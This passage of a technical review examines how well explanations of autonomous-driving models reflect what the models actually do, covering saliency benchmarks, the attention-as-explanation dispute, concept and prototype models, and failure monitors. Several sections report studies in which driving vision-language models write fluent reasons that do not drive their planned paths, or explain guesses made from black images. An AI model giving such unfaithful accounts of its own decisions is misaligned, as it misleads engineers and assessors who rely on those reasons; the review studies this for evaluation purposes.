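| Occlusion | 0.662 | 0.738 | 0.593 |
| Plain gradients | 0.617 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Built-in attention | 0.237 | 0.399 | not tested |

In the table, Integrated Gradients leads every column and Grad-CAM leads none, which contradicts the results section. The table mostly supports the discussion, except that occlusion comes last on scanned objects. The results section also gives completeness scores of 0.55 to 0.60 for scanned objects, but the table has about 0.10 for every method. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

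The benchmark's definition of compactness is also inconsistent. The score is the number of highlighted cells divided by the number of non-empty cells in the input, so a lower score should mean a more compact map, but the paper variously treats lower and higher scores as more compact. It describes the built-in attention as the most compact, especially on CT scans and CAD models. Attention scored 0.95 on the CT scans, so by the paper's formula it highlighted almost as many voxels as there were non-zero voxels in the scan. Grad-CAM scored 21.8 on the CAD models, or about 22 highlighted voxels for every occupied one, so most of its map covered empty space.

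The number of samples is unclear. The paper describes using up to five per class, or at most 20 CT scans, 75 scanned objects and 200 CAD models, so its figure of "approximately 200 samples per dataset" fits only the CAD models. Its test statistics imply about 150, 540 and 2,460 maps for the three datasets, well above the 100, 300 and 1,000 that five samples per class would produce across the methods.

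If the table is right, Grad-CAM and built-in attention were clearly less faithful on the CT scans and CAD models. But the attention maps explain a different network, and some of the gap may be because that network was less confident to begin with, so its score had less room to fall. The four methods hardly differed on the scanned objects, which are closest to LiDAR data, so the benchmark is little help in choosing a method for a LiDAR detector.

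It also tests only classification, on single objects and chest scans rather than driving scenes. A method that explains well why a model labelled an object a chair may not explain why a model estimated a distance of 24.8 metres.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

The low scores for built-in attention add to an older dispute that began with language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that processed film reviews, news articles and medical notes. They reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different output.

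Jain and Wallace found that a network's attention weights often disagreed with its gradients about which words mattered. Across their datasets, the average rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also change the weights without changing the output. In one negative film review, the network's attention was concentrated on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. A reader who saw the second set of weights would draw a quite different conclusion about the same prediction.

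Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but objected to the swapped weights. The network learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its others, so weights found separately for each review don't belong to any model that could have been trained. They also argued that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one, so finding a second doesn't make the first wrong.

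They then proposed their own tests. The simplest replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On records of diabetes patients, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did improve the predictions somewhat there.

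Another test passed the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes data, that network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The original weights therefore carried more information about which words mattered than the alternative ones did. But on a second medical task, anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals, at 0.932 against 0.931, so the reply is persuasive for only some datasets.

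In a more direct test, summarised in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and measured how soon the decision flipped. It flipped sooner when they ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient than by attention alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments, which is a good reason not to assume that either side's conclusion holds for a different kind of network.

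Jain and Wallace found a much higher correlation between attention and gradients, between 0.48 and 0.84, in simpler networks that don't mix information between words before attention. Mixing seems to weaken the link between a token and the word it came from. None of these experiments involved a 3D detector, but a 3D detector also mixes a great deal of information before its queries attend to it, so its attention maps may well have the same weakness.

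An attention-based detector would pass Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test too easily, because a query that averaged all its tokens equally could hardly locate a pedestrian. Passing would show that the detector depends on its attention weights, but not that the weights rank the evidence correctly. Checking the ranking requires a perturbation test on the detector itself, such as the one Beemelmanns and colleagues ran on their Aachen module.

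### What if the detector is reacting to the deletion?

Perturbation tests are disputed because deleting part of an input usually creates something unlike the network's training data, such as a photograph with a black square in it. If the score falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unnatural input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes this problem and cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. If a test ranks a different method first when the replacement pixels are blurred instead of black, it isn't measuring faithfulness alone.

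One response is to retrain the network on inputs with the important regions removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. Nauta and colleagues point out that the test then evaluates a different model from the one that needs explaining. This objection seems decisive for a safety-critical detector, because the assessor needs to know about the model installed in the car.

Other researchers fill the hole with realistic content, either from a generative model or from other data. This keeps the original network but adds a second model whose errors can affect the score. The shape of the hole can also reveal what was deleted, for example when removing exactly the area inside a pedestrian's outline leaves a hole shaped like a pedestrian.

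A more modest safeguard is to try several replacements and check whether the ranking stays the same. *Learn to Rank* averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of perturbation. Averaging can hide differences between the results, so reporting each one separately would be more useful. Comparing every map with random deletions also helps, although scattered holes may affect a network differently from one large hole.

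The critics also object that some methods are now designed to do well on the curves. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps directly for the insertion curve and then examined the network's internal computation. It reports that this computation can change even when the score is good, and that even all-black inputs can produce high confidence. The retained pixels may thus be enough to restore the output without showing how the network reached its original answer.

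Deletion tests suit LiDAR detectors better than image networks in one respect, because LiDAR detectors train on scans in which points are often missing. But deleting a pedestrian's points leaves a gap in the scan of the ground, which can be enough for PointPillars to report an object. The detection score may then stay high, and the test would give a low rating to a saliency map that had correctly ranked the pedestrian's points as important.

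The benchmark's point clouds may have had a similar problem. To remove a point, the benchmark sets its values to zero, which would move the point to the centre of the object rather than delete it. If so, a test that keeps only the top 10% of the points would give the network those points in their original positions and the other 90% at the object's centre. That could explain why every method scored about 0.10 on completeness. Integrated Gradients may also have had an advantage on the CAD models, since it used the same zero baseline as the test.

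The critics are right that a deletion area alone doesn't measure faithfulness. The test is still useful for comparing two maps of the same detector if their ranking stays the same under several kinds of replacement. For the pedestrian, one of these should replace the points on the body with points on the ground that the laser would have reached if nobody had been standing there. This is harder than deleting points, but it comes closer to showing what the detector would have done without the pedestrian.

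### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation applies to only one model. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) asked whether equally accurate models of driving scenes yield the same explanations. The title refers to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

The team converted 2,131 nuScenes scenes into graphs, which the models used instead of sensor data. The graphs describe how objects are placed relative to each other, in terms such as "close" or "far". The models had to link the car's action, such as steering left slowly, to the object that caused it, and human labels gave the correct answer. The team trained 100 tree-based models and 116 graph neural networks with different random seeds, then kept those with at least 95% of the best one's performance, which left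 all 100 tree-based models and 32 of the networks.

For each scene, the team ranked about 40 features by their Shapley values and measured how well the models' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The tree models averaged 0.32 and the networks 0.07. This means the average rank correlation was about 0.31 between any two tree models and 0.04, or almost no correlation, between any two networks. Counting only correct predictions raised W to 0.40 for the tree models and 0.14 for the networks.

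The second increase may not mean much, because excluding the networks that were wrong leaves fewer rankings, and W tends to be higher with fewer rankings, even random ones. By the study's other measure, the networks agreed less when they were right.

The other measure, Fleiss' kappa, is used here to show how far the models chose the same top features. The team found its values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the most influential features reassuring, but that reading may be too generous. Their correction for chance appears to treat each feature as equally likely to be important or unimportant. If so, models that each picked a single top feature at random from 42 would still score about 0.91, because they would agree on nearly all the features they hadn't picked.

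Kendall's W has the opposite weakness. It gives the order of the thirtieth and fortieth features as much weight as the order of the first two, and models can easily differ in how they rank features that hardly matter. Agreement on the important features is probably somewhere between the two impressions, but the published summary doesn't include enough detail to show where.

Disagreement between explanations doesn't show that any of them is wrong, either. Two models may rely on different but equally good cues, such as a pedestrian and a red light when both are reasons to stop. One model may also rely on a coincidence in the training data. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these cases. Some of the disagreement could come from the explanation method itself. They could have estimated how much by varying the method's settings on a single model.

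They also tested only one type of tree model and one network design, but earlier work is consistent with their results. Müller and colleagues, whom they cite, found substantial disagreement between models with identical outputs. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof that, for any classifier, one can build another with the same outputs but arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

A map made for last month's detector may therefore not describe the retrained one, even if the accuracy hasn't changed. An assessor who approved the first version based on its maps would need new maps for the second. Spieker and colleagues suggest looking for features that most good models rely on. That could reveal which cues the data support, but the car runs only one of those models, and that model may rely on different features.

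### What the tests still lack

There is no agreed pass mark for faithfulness. A deletion area of 0.216 is better than 0.376 for the same toy detector, but neither figure shows whether the map is good enough for a safety case. There are plenty of metrics, and about 17% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed proposed a new one. In their survey, 38.2% of users relied on sanity checks, which can rule a method out but can't establish that it is faithful. A pass mark would have to depend on how the map is used. An engineer looking for bugs can tolerate a map that is sometimes wrong, because a false lead wastes only an hour or two. A run-time monitor that acts on the map needs a much lower error rate, and the test would have to report that rate for each property of the box.

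There is also no ground truth to test an explanation against. A dataset like nuScenes records where the pedestrian stood but not which points the detector used. The benchmark's team regret having no expert-annotated maps, but such maps would test plausibility rather than faithfulness, because they would show what people consider important.

Synthetic data comes closer to testing faithfulness directly. Nauta and colleagues describe an artificial set of flower images in which only the colour of a certain part distinguishes the classes, so a faithful explanation should highlight that part. A LiDAR simulator could similarly give a reflective patch to pedestrians and nothing else. The developers would have to confirm that the detector learned to use the patch, for instance by removing it and counting how many pedestrians the detector misses. Even then, an explanation method that correctly highlights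 the patch might fail on the subtler cues in a real street.

Missed objects are the largest gap in these tests. A deletion curve needs a score that can fall, but a missed pedestrian has no box and a score near zero. Even if the network retains a weak candidate, like the motorcycle that scored 0.13 in *DExT*, the score can fall by only 0.13, and noise could easily hide the drop. Localisation scores don't help either, because a map can highlight the pedestrian without showing why the detector rejected the evidence.

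In a more suitable test, the developer would remove whatever the map marks as the cause of the miss, perhaps the parked van beside the pedestrian, and check whether the detector now finds the person. If it does, the map probably identified the cause correctly. Like supplying the true box by hand, this test would work only on labelled recordings.

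## Models built to explain themselves

The alternative to attribution maps is a model designed to be interpretable. Older models pass everything through named concepts or draw a map of the scene before planning, and the newest driving models generate a reason in plain words. In each case, the readable step explains the output only if the output depends on it.

### From sensor data to named concepts

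A concept bottleneck model, a design by Koh and colleagues, works in two steps. A network $g$ turns the input $x$ into scores for a list of named concepts, and a second, usually simpler function $f$ computes the output from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Suppose a bicycle leans against a wall behind the pedestrian at the kerb. The first step scores "head and shoulders" at 0.9, "legs" at 0.8 and "wheels" at 0.7. The second step computes the pedestrian score as head and shoulders plus legs minus wheels, which gives 1.0, and the cyclist score as head and shoulders plus wheels, which gives 1.6. The model wrongly outputs "cyclist". An engineer who reads the concept scores can see why, set "wheels" to zero and get 1.7 for pedestrian and 0.9 for cyclist. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes this kind of correction, which needs no retraining.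 The correction also shows that the fault is in the wheels score, not the final sum.

The example explains only the class. The three scores don't show whether the person is 24.8 or 27 metres away, so a full 3D box would also need geometric concepts, such as where the feet touch the ground.

The first step is also still a deep network. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) links concepts such as "Obstacle: person" to driving actions such as "Stop", and uses Grad-CAM to show which parts of the image produced each concept. These post-hoc maps explain the concepts rather than the driving action, but they need the same faithfulness tests as any other post-hoc map.

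### What the concepts cost, and what they let through

Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, measured the cost in accuracy. Their concepts are 643 short scene descriptions, some from GPT-3.5 and some from nuScenes. A pre-trained network scores how well each description matches the camera image, and a transformer uses the scores from successive frames to predict the steering angle and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The team compared this with models that use ordinary, unreadable image features. These are the mean absolute errors on highway recordings (Comma) and on nuScenes:

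| Image features | Comma, steering | Comma, gap | nuScenes, steering | nuScenes, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| CLIP | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| GapFormer, an earlier model | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive. That is fair for predicting the gap, where it beat three of the four alternatives on Comma, but its steering error on the same dataset was more than 20 times the lowest. The nuScenes results are erratic, probably because the team used only 250 scenes and kept a tenth of them for testing. The table doesn't support any general figure for how much accuracy a model loses by being readable.

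The good result for the gap is also a little suspicious. A description such as "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity" can't specify a distance to within a metre, so the information must have come from somewhere else. One likely source is the sensor history (recent speed, steering angle and gap), which the transformer also receives and which bypasses the concepts.

The scores are another possible source. Together, the 643 finely graded scores can contain more information than their labels suggest, and the ResNet passes on only 512 numbers. If training rewards only final accuracy, the second step can learn to use tiny differences in the scores as a code. In the pedestrian example, a "wheels" score of 0.71 might come to mean a near object and 0.74 a far one. Researchers call this concept leakage. An engineer can look for it by rounding every score to yes or no and checking how much accuracy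 the model loses.

A concept's label can also be inaccurate. If most people in the training images stand near zebra crossings, a score labelled "person" may partly measure white stripes. Adding unsupervised concepts, as the 2022 paper does, lets the model use information that the named concepts leave out, but people then have to guess what the new concepts mean.

### Prototypes

Prototype models compare parts of the input with typical examples learned in training. The best known is ProtoPNet, which might identify a bird's species because its head resembles one in a stored example. According to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of some of the best deep networks.

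Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a version for pedestrians by Feifel and colleagues, whose detector learns specific prototypes in its internal features. Developers can plot these prototypes in two dimensions to see how they cluster before the detector goes into use. A safety assessor might then notice that no prototype resembles a child or a person in a wheelchair. If the detector misses somebody, the developer could start investigating with a list of the nearest prototypes.

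A network that explains its output by showing a similar stored example measures similarity using features it has learned. It may match a pedestrian at the kerb to an example because of the outline of the shoulders, a dark coat or the kerb itself, and showing the two pictures side by side doesn't reveal which. Kuznietsov and colleagues also point out that analysing interpretable models takes AI expertise that many stakeholders don't have.

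### Maps inside end-to-end models

Many end-to-end driving models produce human-readable intermediate outputs as they turn sensor data into a planned path. UniAD and VAD, for example, convert camera images into BEV features. Decoders can turn such features into a map of lanes and road users, or into an occupancy forecast, which predicts which parts of the road will be occupied over the next few seconds.

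The forecast might show the pedestrian as a few occupied cells moving from the kerb into the car's lane. An engineer can use this to check whether the model detected the person and expected them to cross. But if the car brakes, the map doesn't show whether it braked for the pedestrian, because it may also contain a stop line and a slowing van. The planner typically works with the features rather than the finished map, so it can ignore a person the map shows or react to something the map leaves out. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise UniAD and VAD for basing decisions on implicit features instead of explicit reasoning.

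*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020), from Waymo, combines attention with a limit on how much information the planner can use, so that the attention map highlights only a few things, such as particular vehicles. Kim and Bansal report that this slightly improved the accuracy of the planner ChauffeurNet, whereas ordinary visual attention reduced it. But if the map highlights both a pedestrian and a van, it still doesn't show which one caused the car to brake.

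### Reasons in words

A sentence can state the reason that a map leaves out, for example that the car is stopping because a pedestrian is about to cross. BDD-X, a 2018 dataset by Kim and colleagues, was an early attempt to teach networks to produce such sentences. It contains a small set of explanations that people wrote about drivers' behaviour, so networks trained on it learn to give plausible reasons that may not be faithful.

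Later datasets such as DriveGPT4 and LingoQA used automated or partly automated methods to produce richer text. DriveLM and others added chains of reasoning from perception to planning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises many of these datasets for vague advice to "be cautious" and irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Annotators for some datasets could also see the whole video, so their written reasons could refer to events that hadn't happened yet.

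NVIDIA's own model, also called Alpamayo-R1, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in the car's recent motion and images from several cameras and produces both text and a driving path. It first writes a short "chain of causation" that connects something in the scene to a decision. A separate decoder then uses the scene and the text to produce a path of 64 points at ten per second.

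Most of the results for these models come from recorded data or simulators, but NVIDIA also reports city road tests of Alpamayo-R1, with a latency of 99 milliseconds from input to path. Those tests put the model at the prototype stage. Its decoder also receives the text it generates, so that text might even count as a deployed explanation, depending on how much the decoder uses it.

### What happens when the cameras go black

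A model that bases its answers on images should answer differently when the images are removed. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on clean images, images damaged in 15 ways, and completely black images. On multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with images and 59.5% without them. People who saw the clean images answered 93.3% correctly.

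The models could guess because the questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, and objects in the same position often do the same thing. They also wrote plausible explanations for these guesses. Most models didn't mention damage to an image unless the question did.

Some models behaved differently. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%. Random guessing would give about 33%, so these models may often have declined to choose an answer, which is arguably the right response to a black image. These are also fairly old, mostly general-purpose models, so the result is better evidence about the test than about current driving systems.

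Song and colleagues trained their own driving models on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. They withheld different inputs and scored the planned path over three seconds on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, and data on motion and route | 92.56 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.58 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 |
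| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 |
| Full version, with images from a contradictory scene | 92.36 |
| Full version, with a contradictory decision in the reasoning | 92.39 |

A version of the model without visual input did as well as the full version, apparently by continuing the car's recent motion. In another test, the team mirrored the sideways part of that motion in the input, and in every case they checked, the model wrote a correct reason for going one way but planned a path the other way.

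Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. That seems right for their models. But a blind planner scores 92.92 on the benchmark, so the benchmark can't be testing perception very well. A model might depend more on its reasoning in scenes where continuing straight ahead is wrong.

### Changing the reason, or removing its object

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a more precise test on four existing models. They left the images alone, changed the model's written reason and measured how far the path moved. Because a model may react to any change in wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

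$$\Delta = D(\text{path after edit}, \text{original path}) - D(\text{path after paraphrase}, \text{original path})$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

Alpamayo-1.5, a later model from NVIDIA, reacted most to changed meaning. Rewriting its decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, which was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted much more to having the text removed or replaced with filler (15.65% on average) than to a change in its meaning (3.26%). Reversing ORION's stated decision had no larger effect than a paraphrase.

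The 19.46% figure isn't obviously small, although Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasons and actions as weak. It compares rewriting one sentence with blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. A figure of 100% would also be undesirable, because the car should follow the camera if it shows a pedestrian and a faulty sentence says the road is clear. A planner that relied on the sentence alone would be easier to explain, but one wrong sentence could cause a crash.

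The same team then removed the object that a model had named as its reason, using software that fills in the background, and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the path didn't always match the new text. The team doesn't report how often the two differed.

They also checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths that came with them. AutoVLA's path went in the stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because the team judged direction by which side the path ended on. A typical Alpamayo statement is that the car will "nudge right" around an obstacle, but on a road that bends left, a car can do that and still end up on the left.

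AutoVLA's text nearly always matched its path, yet changing the meaning of the text had little effect, so agreement alone doesn't show that the text influences the path. The scene probably determines both. Alpamayo-1.5 has nearly the opposite pattern. It responds to edits to its text, but its stated direction hardly helps predict where the car will go. The Alpamayo-R1 checkpoint in this study lacked the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA describes in its paper, so the results may not apply to the version that NVIDIA tested on the road.

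*EDCT-Bench*, by Ding, Vasa and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz (2026), uses a related method to test vision-language models. It edits the visual details that a model's explanation cites, including details in driving scenes, and checks whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image. The models often failed this test.

Removing an object is an easier test than adding one, since a model has little reason to mention something that isn't there. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to insert hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes, and then to judge the responses. Alpamayo-1.5's text responded appropriately to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%. Both responded, with the reason matching the action, in only 4.6%.

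The models had never trained on AI-generated images, so these figures probably understate how they would respond to a real cyclist. But they illustrate that a written explanation, like a heat map, can't reveal what the model missed. If the model doesn't detect the cyclist, its explanation will fluently describe a clear road.

### Rudin's argument and raw 3D data

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in places, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age. If a readable model performs as well, there is no good reason to use a black box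 where lives or liberty are at stake.

The usual reply is that laser points and pixels aren't meaningful on their own, and that a deep network is so far the most accurate way to detect a person at 24.8 metres among tens of thousands of points. The evidence mostly supports this reply. ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, classifies images and doesn't have to locate objects in 3D. ChauffeurNet starts from objects that have already been detected. Echterhoff and colleagues' model predicts a steering angle and a gap, not boxes. No published concept or prototype model seems to produce 3D boxes from raw LiDAR and camera data as accurately as the leading black-box detectors. This doesn't prove that such a model is impossible, and few teams seem to have tried to build one.

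Rudin's argument is much stronger for the step after perception. Once perception has produced a list of objects, each object's class, distance and heading are meaningful inputs, and readable rules can use them to decide when to brake, as they did in SAFEXPLAIN's simulated car.

The newest evidence on accuracy, from models that write out their reasons, is mixed. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. Foutter and colleagues warn that such gains don't show that the reasons are faithful, since text can improve a plan without reflecting how the model arrived at it. They trained a driving model with an extra reward for consistency between the scene, the stated reasons and the path. It produced fully consistent outputs 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, and its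 path error was modestly higher, by about 4%. However, Gemini both supplied the labels for the reward and judged the results. In the test with added hazards, the new model's stated reason and action both responded in 7.6% of cases, or about five scenes, compared with about three for Alpamayo-1.5.

Other developers are moving away from written reasoning. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites findings that it can make planning worse in some situations, and replaces it with reasoning in the network's internal numbers. To keep those numbers tied to the physical scene, it trains them to match the features of other models that capture geometry and motion. This may well produce better paths, but a passenger or an accident investigator would no longer have a written explanation to read.

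## Whether explanations help anyone find errors

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to help an engineer find an error. For example, a detector might place a pedestrian at 27 metres instead of 24.8 because the LiDAR's time stamps lag by 160 milliseconds while the car approaches at 50 km/h. A faithful map of the laser points the detector used would highlight those on the pedestrian's body, but it would not show the engineer that the time stamps were late.

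An explanation has to be judged by how much it helps with a task beyond the information the user already has. A monitor already has the detector's confidence, and a developer has the recordings and error statistics. In most measurements for monitors, simpler signals work better than explanations, while the evidence that explanations help developers consists mainly of examples.

### Turning a map into an alarm

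The cheapest test leaves people out altogether. In *XC*, Gu and colleagues turned attribution maps into a single number and checked whether it could tell real detections from false ones. Their reasoning was that if PointPillars reports a pedestrian, most of the evidence should lie where the pedestrian is. Let $a_c$ be the positive attribution in grid cell $c$, ignoring cells below 0.1. The score is the share of attribution that falls inside the predicted box, either by sum or by count:

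$$\text{XC}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{box}} a_c}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{grid}} a_c}, \qquad \text{XC}_{\text{count}} = \frac{n_{\text{box}}}{n_{\text{grid}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells that pass the 0.1 threshold. The team enlarged every box by 20 centimetres on each side so that cells on the edge of an object would count as inside.

If the pedestrian's box holds four such cells with attributions totaling 1.5, and a single stray cell across the street also has 1.5, the summed score is 0.5 and the counted score is 0.8. Counting reduces the stray cell's influence, and it usually worked better in the experiments. The team also computed both scores from negative attributions, which mark cells that lowered the class score.

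The test used three PointPillars models on KITTI, with about 67,000 predicted boxes each, and one model on Waymo, with 94,000 boxes. The table compares the best overall version of XC with the number of laser points in the box and the detector's own class score. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the more demanding measure when real objects are rare, as on KITTI, where only 7% of the pedestrian boxes were real.

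| Boxes and measure | Laser points in box | Best XC score | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all classes, AUROC | 0.720 | 0.908 | 0.971 |
| KITTI, pedestrians, AUROC | 0.832 | 0.894 | 0.958 |
| KITTI, pedestrians, AUPR | 0.250 | 0.572 | 0.759 |
| Waymo, all classes, AUROC | 0.701 | 0.793 | 0.965 |
| Waymo, pedestrians, AUROC | 0.614 | 0.651 | 0.927 |

The class score beat XC on every measure in both datasets. The detector already outputs the class score, while XC needs a backward pass for every box. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of more than 100%, which is correct for pedestrians on KITTI when XC is compared with counting points.

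The comparison may slightly understate XC's relative performance. With so few real boxes, the set must have contained many weak candidates, which are easy to reject by class score. A car would discard most of these before planning, and the class score might do less well on the boxes that remained.

Gu and colleagues also trained a tiny network to combine the class score with four XC scores. For pedestrian boxes with fewer than 100 laser points, AUPR rose from 0.492 to 0.540. With more points the gain was about 0.01, and for cars there was almost none. The map therefore helped most where the detector had the least data. However, the team copied each box several times before splitting the data, so copies of one box could land in both the training and validation sets. The effect is probably minor because a network this small can't memorise much, but the gain is also small.

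### The better-looking map did worse

Gu and colleagues computed XC from plain gradients and from Integrated Gradients, a more rigorous method that takes more computation. For pedestrians on KITTI, every score based on Integrated Gradients had a lower AUPR than a simple count of the laser points.

The cause is the method's last step, which multiplies each attribution by the cell's value and so sets the attribution of every empty cell to zero. The remaining attributions gather in and around the box whether or not it contains a real object, so the score can no longer separate correct boxes from false ones. Removing the multiplication raised the average AUPR for pedestrians from 0.149 to 0.321, and plain gradients reached 0.547.

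Gu and colleagues point out that the same multiplication makes the maps look cleaner. An engineer choosing between the methods by eye would probably have picked the wrong one for this task.

It is also debatable whether XC works as an explanation. The version that did best counts negative attributions, which mark cells that were evidence against the object. There is no obvious reason why evidence against a pedestrian should be concentrated inside a real pedestrian's box, so the score may just be a useful statistic of the network's gradients. PointPillars also relies on cut-outs in the ground, which can lie outside the box, so XC would give some detections a lower score for using sound evidence.

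### Do readable monitors beat confidence?

Newer monitors use concepts or internal activity instead of attribution maps. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes the concept bottleneck monitor that SafeX later adopted. The monitor cuts the predicted box out of the camera image, removes the colour and scores five parts of a person: head, arm, torso, leg and hand. Cars have their own list, which includes wheels and licence plates. If the parts don't match the class the detector reported, the monitor raises an alarm, and an engineer can see which parts were missing.

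Without fine-tuning, the monitor caught 4% of the roughly 3,000 pedestrians that a detector had apparently hallucinated, and one in five of its alarms was correct. For cars, it caught 12%. After fine-tuning on another detector's mistakes, it caught 95% of the false pedestrian boxes, and 72% of its alarms were correct.

This result is hard to judge. Flagging every box would catch 100% of the false ones, with precision equal to the share of boxes that are false, but the results tables don't give that share. The tables also don't include a comparison with the detector's own confidence. The fine-tuning labels apparently recorded only whether a box was false, so the "arm" score could have stopped meaning "arm" during fine-tuning.

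The monitor also needed protection, because a readable monitor can evidently be at least as fragile as the system it checks. On brightened images, an ordinary concept model's accuracy on people fell from 89% to 34%, while the version that strips out colour still scored 86%.

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) compares concepts with confidence as ways to detect failures, though only in classifying photographs and satellite images. Each class has a list of $K$ visual features, and the method finds the $K$ features across all the lists that best match the image. If the prediction is sound, these should all belong to the predicted class. With $K = 5$, an image that matches three pedestrian features and two cyclist features gets a confidence of 0.6, and the cyclist features suggest what confused the model.

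In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) predict from a 2D detector's internal features whether it has missed anything in the frame. Their monitor uses attention to combine four layers of the network, and they present the attention weights as the interpretable part. Yatbaz and colleagues don't present any part of their monitor for missed 3D objects as interpretable. It reduces each channel of the detector's internal activity to five numbers, such as the mean and the maximum, and passes the numbers from four frames to a small network. Its input is almost 2,000 numbers per frame, which is too many for a person to read.

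The table compares each monitor against confidence on the same task. Tasks differ between rows, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Monitor | What a person can read | Task | Monitor, AUROC | Confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Share of evidence inside the box | False 3D boxes, KITTI | 0.908 | 0.971 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Named visual features | Wrong labels, ImageNet | 0.806 | 0.789 |
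| Nguyen and colleagues | Named visual features | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.859 | 0.860 |
| Keser and Knoll | Weights of four layers | Frames with 2D misses, KITTI | 0.842 | 0.735 |
| Keser and Knoll | Weights of four layers | Frames with 2D misses, BDD100K | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Nothing | Frames with 3D misses, nuScenes | 0.704 | 0.436 |

The two rows for Keser and Knoll use different detectors and show the largest and the smallest gain over confidence in their four tests.

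The monitors that clearly outperform confidence scores read the network's internal activity, but the part a person can interpret seems to contribute little to their performance. When Keser and Knoll replaced the attention with a plain average over the layers, AUROC on KITTI fell only from 0.842 to 0.820. Attention helped more at the chosen alarm threshold, where the monitor missed 20% of the faulty frames with it and 28% without it. But an engineer can learn from the attention weights only that the second layer mattered most on KITTI and the third on BDD100K, not which pedestrian the detector missed or why.

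Concepts do somewhat better in the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues use them to detect failures about as well as confidence does, and also get a readable reason, with little or no loss of accuracy. That would be a decent argument for using concepts in a 3D detector if the result held there, but we can't assume it does, because a photograph of one object is a much easier case than a street.

Better calibration wouldn't change these results much, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the usual calibration methods keep that order. So far, adding explanations to confidence scores has improved error detection slightly for sparse pedestrians and by almost nothing measurable elsewhere.

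### Where uncertainty fails

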